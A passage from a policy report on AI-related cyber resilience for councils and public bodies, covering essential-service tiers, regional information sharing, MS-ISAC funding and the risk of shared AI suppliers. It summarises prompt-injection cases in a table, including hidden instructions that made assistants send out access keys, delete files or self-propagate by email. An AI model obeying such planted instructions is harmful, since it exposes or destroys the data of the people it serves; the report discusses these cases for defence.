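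The proposal has three tiers. The top tier contains functions whose loss would threaten life, public order, the financial system or the constitution within minutes or hours, such as emergency lines, population registers and control of the electricity grid. The second contains services, such as taxes and benefits, that can run in a reduced form for hours or days. The third covers the wider economy and includes local government back offices. A politically important service does not belong in the top tier if it can run acceptably in a reduced form, and the law should limit the size of that tier.

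For each top-tier function, the state would keep a register of its dependencies, their suppliers and what would replace each one if supply failed. It would also rehearse the replacements on a published schedule, since the authors argue that an untested fallback can't be relied on. Their best evidence is from 2017, when a flaw in the chips of Estonian identity cards led the government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 cards. They say the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove their identity. This is partly the government's account of its own success, but it does illustrate the value of a backup that people already use.

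None of the fictional authority's three systems would clearly belong in the top tier, but the authority can apply the same method to its services. Emergency repairs for a home without heating might have to resume within an hour, while refunds could wait a week. The authority would then spend most of its rehearsal time on repairs.

The paper covers attacks on AI systems themselves in much less detail. It treats AI mainly as a tool that makes attackers faster and that defenders need in order to keep up. It recommends short-lived credentials for software agents, careful purchasing of AI tools for defence, and approved tools to replace shadow AI. It does not discuss prompt injection or poisoned models, even though it proposes that AI sort security alerts and contain minor incidents without waiting for a person. Those alerts can include text written by an attacker, so a defensive AI system would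 need the same limits on its tools as System B.

The tiers also measure how long a country can do without a service. A poisoned model may stay available while giving wrong answers. The repair model in the example was never offline, yet it may have left families in damp homes for weeks. The paper's proposal to sign important records would not have caught this, because a signature on a bad decision is still valid. The authority should therefore also record in its register how long wrong results could continue before someone noticed.

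Another proposal would require public bodies and essential operators to disclose serious incidents to the public within 24 hours. This would be in addition to NIS2's early warning, which goes to the authorities. Disclosure would help residents protect themselves, but an attacker might also learn from it that staff had noticed the attack. The first public statement could cover which services are unavailable and what residents should do, without describing the attack method.

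### Practising the response

CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two exercises in 2024 in which government, industry and international participants talked through an AI security incident. According to CISA, the first lasted four hours and simulated an incident in an AI-enabled system. Participants worked through how their organisations would cooperate and share information.

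CISA used the lessons in its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025. The playbook explains how AI developers, suppliers and users can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities to CISA, what information to include and what the agency may do with it. A report could help other organisations recognise the same attack, but it does not replace any notice required by law.

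These exercises concentrated on communication between organisations, so the authority also has to practise its own part. It could give the duty team the System B alert at 10:00, tell them the supplier is not answering the phone, and time how long they take to cut off the tools, find the hostile email and write the first notice. Meanwhile, two officers would process real refunds by hand. The authority should run the test on an ordinary working day with whoever is on duty, because an attack may come when the one engineer who understands the system is on holiday.

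## Coordinating across a region

When an authority finds a hostile email in its AI assistant's mailbox, its neighbours need to know, because the attacker can send the same email that day to any that use the same product. Councils in one part of a country can pass on such warnings and share work that each would otherwise repeat, and national agencies can do the same within a group of countries. Each body still has to make the decisions that depend on how it uses its system.

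### Which work to share

A task is worth doing jointly if the result would be much the same for everyone. When 40 councils receive the same audit report from a supplier, one team can study it for all of them. But the right permissions for an email assistant depend on each council's records and staff.

| Task | What a region can do jointly | What each body still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier checks | Study audits, components and data terms once | Confirm that it bought the same product and version |
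| Testing | Attack the common product with a shared set of attacks | Test its own permissions and connectors |
| Alerts | Collect reports of attacks and warn everyone | Search its own logs and suspend its own tools |
| Contracts | Draft model terms and negotiate as a group | Decide which data to connect |
| Exercises | Rehearse a failure that affects everyone at once | Time its own staff working without the system |
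| Permissions | Suggest safe default settings | Set and enforce the limits |
| Fallback | Arrange for councils to lend each other staff | Keep a working method and people who know it |
| Acceptance of risk | Supply evidence | Name the person who decides |

Suppose a proper supplier check takes ten working days. Forty councils working separately would need 400 days in total, so most would skip it. If a joint team spends 20 days on the check and each council spends half a day on its own settings, the total is 40 days. A group of councils may also get contract terms that a global cloud company would refuse a single council, such as notice of model changes.

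Councils may treat a joint check as permission to connect the product to any system. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, raises a related concern about small firms that leave security controls to their AI vendors, whose controls may differ from the firms' own. A joint team should therefore record which version it examined, which tools were connected and when the result expires. If a council then gives the product access to housing records that the team did not consider, its director has to accept the risk.

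A useful alert about prompt injection includes the hostile text, but if the recipients' AI assistants process their email, the alert could carry the attack. To avoid this, the sender can put the text in an encrypted attachment and describe it in ordinary words in the message. Staff should also remove residents' details before sending the alert, since investigators elsewhere need only the hidden instruction, the model version and the tool calls.

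### The EU, South-East Asia and the Gulf

The European Union has the most formal arrangement of the three. Its cyber security agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat for a network of national incident response teams and organises Cyber Europe, a large exercise held about every two years. The Cyber Resilience Act makes ENISA responsible for the platform that receives manufacturers' reports. One report about a flawed AI product can therefore reach several national teams, although a town council would normally hear about it from its own national team.

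ENISA published a survey of threats to AI in 2020, advice on securing machine learning algorithms in 2021 and a framework of good practice in 2023. The framework has three layers: ordinary security for the underlying infrastructure, controls specific to AI, and further controls for particular sectors, such as energy and health. This structure suits a public body that already has a security programme. However, all three documents appeared before public bodies had much experience with AI agents, so a team responsible for a system like System C, the refund agent, also needs more recent advice.

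The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) opened a regional computer emergency response team in Singapore in October 2024. The team helps national teams exchange warnings and practise together but does not replace them. ASEAN's incident drill that year covered attacks that use AI, not attacks on an organisation's own AI. ASEAN's 2024 guide to AI governance and ethics includes security among its principles, but the guide is voluntary and general. The national documents from Malaysia and Singapore offer deployers in the region controls that are easier to apply.

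In the Gulf, national work on AI security is easier to find than joint work. Qatar's National Cyber Security Agency issued guidelines on adopting AI securely in 2024. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) describes cyber drills in Saudi Arabia, where a state-backed technology company tests containment, crisis management and coordination between sectors during major events such as the Hajj pilgrimage. The description is wholly favourable and gives no results. It mentions AI-driven misinformation but no drill in which an attacker takes over an AI system, so it is evidence of little beyond practice in crisis coordination.

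### The American sharing centre after 2025

In the United States, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) sends alerts to state and local governments, monitors some of their networks and helps them respond to incidents. For more than 20 years, federal money let them join for free.

According to the *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ* from the Center for Internet Security, the non-profit that runs MS-ISAC, the federal government cancelled funding for ten categories of MS-ISAC's work on 6 March 2025, including threat analysis and incident response. The non-profit temporarily paid for those services. The rest of the federal agreement ended on 30 September 2025, and MS-ISAC began to depend on membership fees. Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center* (2025) put the cut announced in March at $10 million and reported that CISA would offer grants and free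 services instead.

Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that MS-ISAC's membership fell from 18,574 organisations to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%. All 56 states and territories had been members, and 23 remained. Just over half of the remaining members belonged because their state paid for all its localities. Nearly 500 local bodies lost access when Washington State left because of a budget deficit.

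The fall in membership probably overstates the loss of active participants, because MS-ISAC began by removing non-paying members that used few of its services. Some members also left by choice, including Kentucky, which reviewed its own security programmes and decided that membership was not worth the cost. But the smallest bodies have little protection from the fees, as only 254 of the 1,592 members with annual budgets below $25 million received free or discounted membership.

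Non-members can still read some alerts, but later than members. The Center for Internet Security says advisories typically appear on its website within 72 hours of the email to members, and that public versions of its threat reports follow after about two weeks. The first attacks on the March 2026 Langflow flaw came within a day, so a three-day delay could be too long. A council that isn't a member should subscribe directly to its suppliers' security notices.

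A smaller group also learns about fewer attacks. Suppose all 40 councils in an area belong to a sharing centre, and then 28 leave, which is about the same proportion that MS-ISAC lost. If an attacker hits three councils at random, the chance that none of them is still a member is:

*(28 × 27 × 26) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 0.33, or 33%*

About a third of the time, the attack would then hit none of the centre's members, whereas before the departures it would always have hit three. This only illustrates what the group loses when members leave, because a victim outside the group could still report the attack and the centre has other sources.

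The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* claims that automation and more varied data have offset the effect of staff cuts on its threat intelligence. That may be true of the reports the Center publishes, but it is judging its own product while trying to sell memberships. Its data sources had shrunk slightly by June, though they still included about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 network sensors.

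Network sensors are of limited use against prompt injection, which may produce only normal network traffic. To warn others about such attacks, MS-ISAC needs members to send the relevant parts of their prompt and tool-call logs.

Funding for the MS-ISAC was still unsettled in late 2026. MeriTalk's *Warner Bill Would Restore Funding for MS-ISAC Cyber Program* describes a Senate bill that would provide $50 million a year from fiscal year 2027 and make the services free again. The Center for Internet Security's *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* says that state and local governments can now spend a federal cyber security grant on membership. That grant may also end, and StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026) reports that technology leaders from Florida, New York and Tennessee were asking Congress in November to renew the programme.

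### Prompt injection advice for state and local governments

Of the sharing arrangements compared here, the American one has published the most specific advice on prompt injection for local bodies. The Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections*, a white paper published on 18 March 2026, is written for state, local, tribal and territorial governments. It describes prompt injection as "likely an increasing threat" to them because they use generative AI widely, the technology is vulnerable to such attacks, and attackers intend to target it.

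The first of these reasons has some support. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* cites a 2025 survey of 51 state and territorial chief information officers, in which 82% said employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier. These figures are percentages of officers who reported such use, not of employees who use AI, and they do not show how many of the tools can read outside text or open confidential records.

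In its announcement, the Center for Internet Security's *New CIS Report Warns Prompt Injection Attacks Pose Growing Risk* (2026), the organisation says that the paper contains "real-world examples" of attackers using prompt injection. Help Net Security calls several of the cases proof-of-concept scenarios, and the details mostly support that description:

| Case | What happened | What it supports |
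|---|---|---|
| Antigravity, a Google programming tool | In a demonstration, instructions hidden in a documentation page made the assistant send code and a cloud access key to an outside address that the default settings allowed | The attack works on a real product |
| Amazon Q, a programming assistant | An update in July 2025 contained a prompt telling the agent to delete files and cloud data; Amazon issued a patch two days later | Hostile instructions can arrive in a software release |
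| Morris II | A prompt in an email entered an assistant's document store and caused it to send further emails containing the same prompt and private data | An injection can copy itself between assistants |
| GeminiJack | Instructions in shared documents or calendar entries caused Google's enterprise search to send data out; Google later changed the design | One planted document can expose data from elsewhere |

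The Amazon Q case is the closest to an attack in the wild, and it came through the supply chain rather than a stranger's email. None of the four accounts names a government victim. The white paper cites "open-source reporting", not attacks seen at MS-ISAC's members, for its statement that attackers are already testing prompt injection. The cases are good reasons to limit what an assistant can do, but a county cannot use them to estimate how likely it is to be attacked this year.

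The Center for Internet Security makes six main recommendations: setting rules for staff use of generative AI, applying least privilege, requiring human approval before a tool runs code or makes a high-impact change, keeping an inventory of what AI tools can access, training staff, and including AI in penetration tests. The case for least privilege is the strongest. The case for training is weaker because staff cannot see hidden text.

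A sharing centre could write the rules and training once for all the counties and arrange group prices for testing, but each county would still have to remove its assistant's excess permissions itself.

SecurityBrief UK reports that the organisation also wrote three guides with the companies Astrix and Cequence. The guides extend its general security controls to language models, agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. The resources listed with the Center for Internet Security's *Episode 185*, a podcast episode on prompt injection, include AI playbooks for state and local security leaders. A county that already follows the organisation's general controls could start with the three guides, bearing in mind that vendors helped write them.

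### Regional centres in the UK

Police forces in England and Wales worked with businesses and universities to set up regional cyber resilience centres for smaller firms and charities, whereas MS-ISAC serves governments. Students work in the centres under professional supervision, which keeps prices low and gives them experience. Typical services include staff training, reviews of security policies, and checks for vulnerabilities in websites and networks.

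These services matter to councils because small firms and charities deliver care, housing repairs and other public services. But the checks they offer mostly concern ordinary security, so a charity that has connected an AI assistant to its mailbox should ask whether its centre can also test the assistant and its permissions. If it can't, the ordinary checks are still useful but do not cover the assistant.

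### Gaps between regions and organisations

The World Economic Forum argues that uneven ability to deal with cyber risk, which it calls "cyber inequity", puts whole supply chains at risk. In its 2026 survey, 37% of respondents from non-governmental organisations rated their organisation's cyber resilience as insufficient, as did 23% of those in the public sector and 11% of those in the private sector. Small organisations were twice as likely as large ones to report insufficient resilience. A lack of security skills was a major obstacle for 46% of the small organisations and 29% of the large ones.

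The regional differences were larger. In Latin America and the Caribbean, 65% of respondents said their organisation lacked critical people and skills, as did 63% in sub-Saharan Africa. Only 13% of respondents in Latin America and the Caribbean were confident that their country could respond to a major attack on critical infrastructure, compared with 84% in the Middle East and North Africa. The 84% may reflect better preparation or more trust in government, and the survey cannot separate the two.

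The regional percentages are weak evidence about any one country, because the survey had fewer than nine participants per country on average. The World Economic Forum collected 873 responses between 25 August and 1 October 2025 and kept 804 from qualified participants in 92 countries. They included 316 chief information security officers, 105 chief executives and 123 other senior executives, along with academics, civil society and public-sector security leaders. The Forum doesn't describe the participants as a random sample.

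The survey's best-known finding is easy to misread. The World Economic Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI-related vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk of 2025. But the survey question, printed beside the chart in the Forum's report, asked whether each of several risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same. As Computer Weekly correctly reported, 87% said that risks from AI had increased and 13% were neutral. The head of the Forum's cybersecurity centre repeated the "fastest-growing" wording in October, in an interview for *Geopolitics and the cyber resilience gap belong in your threat model* (Zorz, 2026).

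The share of people who think a risk has grown does not measure how much it has grown. If everyone believed that AI risks had risen by 1% and half believed that fraud had doubled, AI would score 100% and fraud 50%. The survey also did not count incidents. Respondents could reasonably say that AI vulnerabilities had increased because their organisation had installed more AI tools, or because they had read more about attacks, even if they had not suffered one.

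The Forum also found that 48% of chief executives who rated their organisation highly resilient had increased their engagement with government agencies or information-sharing groups, compared with 6% of those who rated its resilience insufficient. The published percentages for the two groups all fit totals of 27 and 16 people, so the comparison may be between 13 executives and one. Cooperation may improve resilience, but well-staffed organisations also have more time to cooperate.

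The survey is more useful for deciding whom a region should help first. Among all respondents, 64% said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before use, up from 37% a year earlier. But only 20% of organisations with insufficient resilience reviewed their AI tools regularly, compared with 71% of highly resilient ones. If a regional team publishes a long framework and leaves each council to apply it, the councils with the most staff will probably benefit most. A completed supplier check, or a tester who visits for a day, would help the others more.

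### When forty councils use one supplier

A region can most easily share supplier checks, tests and contracts if every council buys the same AI system, but then one failure can affect them all.

Suppose 40 councils each face a 5% chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 40 × 0.05 = 2, whether or not the councils share a system. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly *k* councils fail is:

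*C(40, k) × 0.05ᵏ × 0.95⁴⁰⁻ᵏ*

Here, C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* councils from 40. Adding the results for every *k* from 10 to 40 gives a probability of about 0.002% that ten or more councils would fail in the same year, or about once in 48,000 years. If all 40 use one system that fails for everyone at once, the probability that they all fail together in any year is 5%, or about once in 20 years.

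| Arrangement | Expected failures a year | Chance of no failures | Chance of ten or more | Chance that all 40 fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 independent systems | 2 | 13% | 0.002% | Almost zero |
| One shared system | 2 | 95% | 5% | 5% |
| Two independent systems, 20 councils each | 2 | 90% | 10% | 0.25% |
| One shared system that is five times safer | 0.4 | 99% | 1% | 1% |

The demands on the region can differ greatly even when the average is the same. Suppose a regional response team can restore two councils a week. If two fail, both are working again within a week, but if all 40 fail, the last one waits 20 weeks. Neighbours could lend staff to two councils but not to 40. The supplier may be able to fix a shared fault for everyone at once, but each council still has to find its own affected residents, and no patch can recover leaked data.

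A shared supplier may also be much safer, partly because it can patch the service for all 40 councils at once. In the last row of the table, the shared system has a 1% yearly chance of failure, and the expected number of failures falls from 2 to 0.4. A region that cares only about the average should choose it. But ten or more councils are still about 480 times more likely to fail in the same year than with independent systems, so the region has to decide whether it could survive a year like that.

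Independence is hard to achieve. Forty councils could buy from 40 software firms that all rent the same model, as the fictional authority's two suppliers do. Different models can also share weaknesses. If each council has a 4% chance of a failure of its own and there is a 1% chance of a failure that affects all 40, each council's total risk is still about 5%, but the chance of ten or more failures rises from 0.002% to about 1%. The 0.002% figure is a best case because it assumes that failures are independent.

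The World Economic Forum's examples of real failures in shared services have so far been conventional. In September 2025, an attack on check-in and boarding systems used by several major European airports caused delays and cancellations. The next month, a configuration error at Amazon Web Services affected thousands of organisations. These cases show how widely a supplier's problem can spread, but they do not show how often AI systems fail.

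Dividing the councils between two suppliers makes a failure that affects all 40 much less likely, but it makes failures that affect 20 more frequent and doubles the work of checking and testing. It is worthwhile only if the 20 affected councils could manage with help from the other 20, and if the two suppliers use different models and hosting companies.

A region that prefers one supplier can still limit how far a failure spreads. Each council should have its own credentials and limits on what the system may open or pay, so that a stolen key exposes the records of one council instead of 40. The supplier can release routine model updates to five councils first and to the others a week later, with an exception for urgent security fixes. Councils can also keep fallbacks that do not use the supplier. These measures would not stop an attacker who takes over the supplier's central controls, so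 the joint team should spend much of its time checking those controls.

The World Economic Forum found that only 33% of organisations had mapped their supply chains comprehensively and 27% had simulated incidents or practised recovery with partners. A region could start by listing the model, hosting company and connectors behind each council's AI systems, similar to the register of dependencies that Estonia's white paper proposes for essential functions. It could then hold an exercise in which every council loses the service of the most frequently listed company at the same time. This would show councils that had planned to borrow housing officers from their neighbours that the neighbours would need those officers too.
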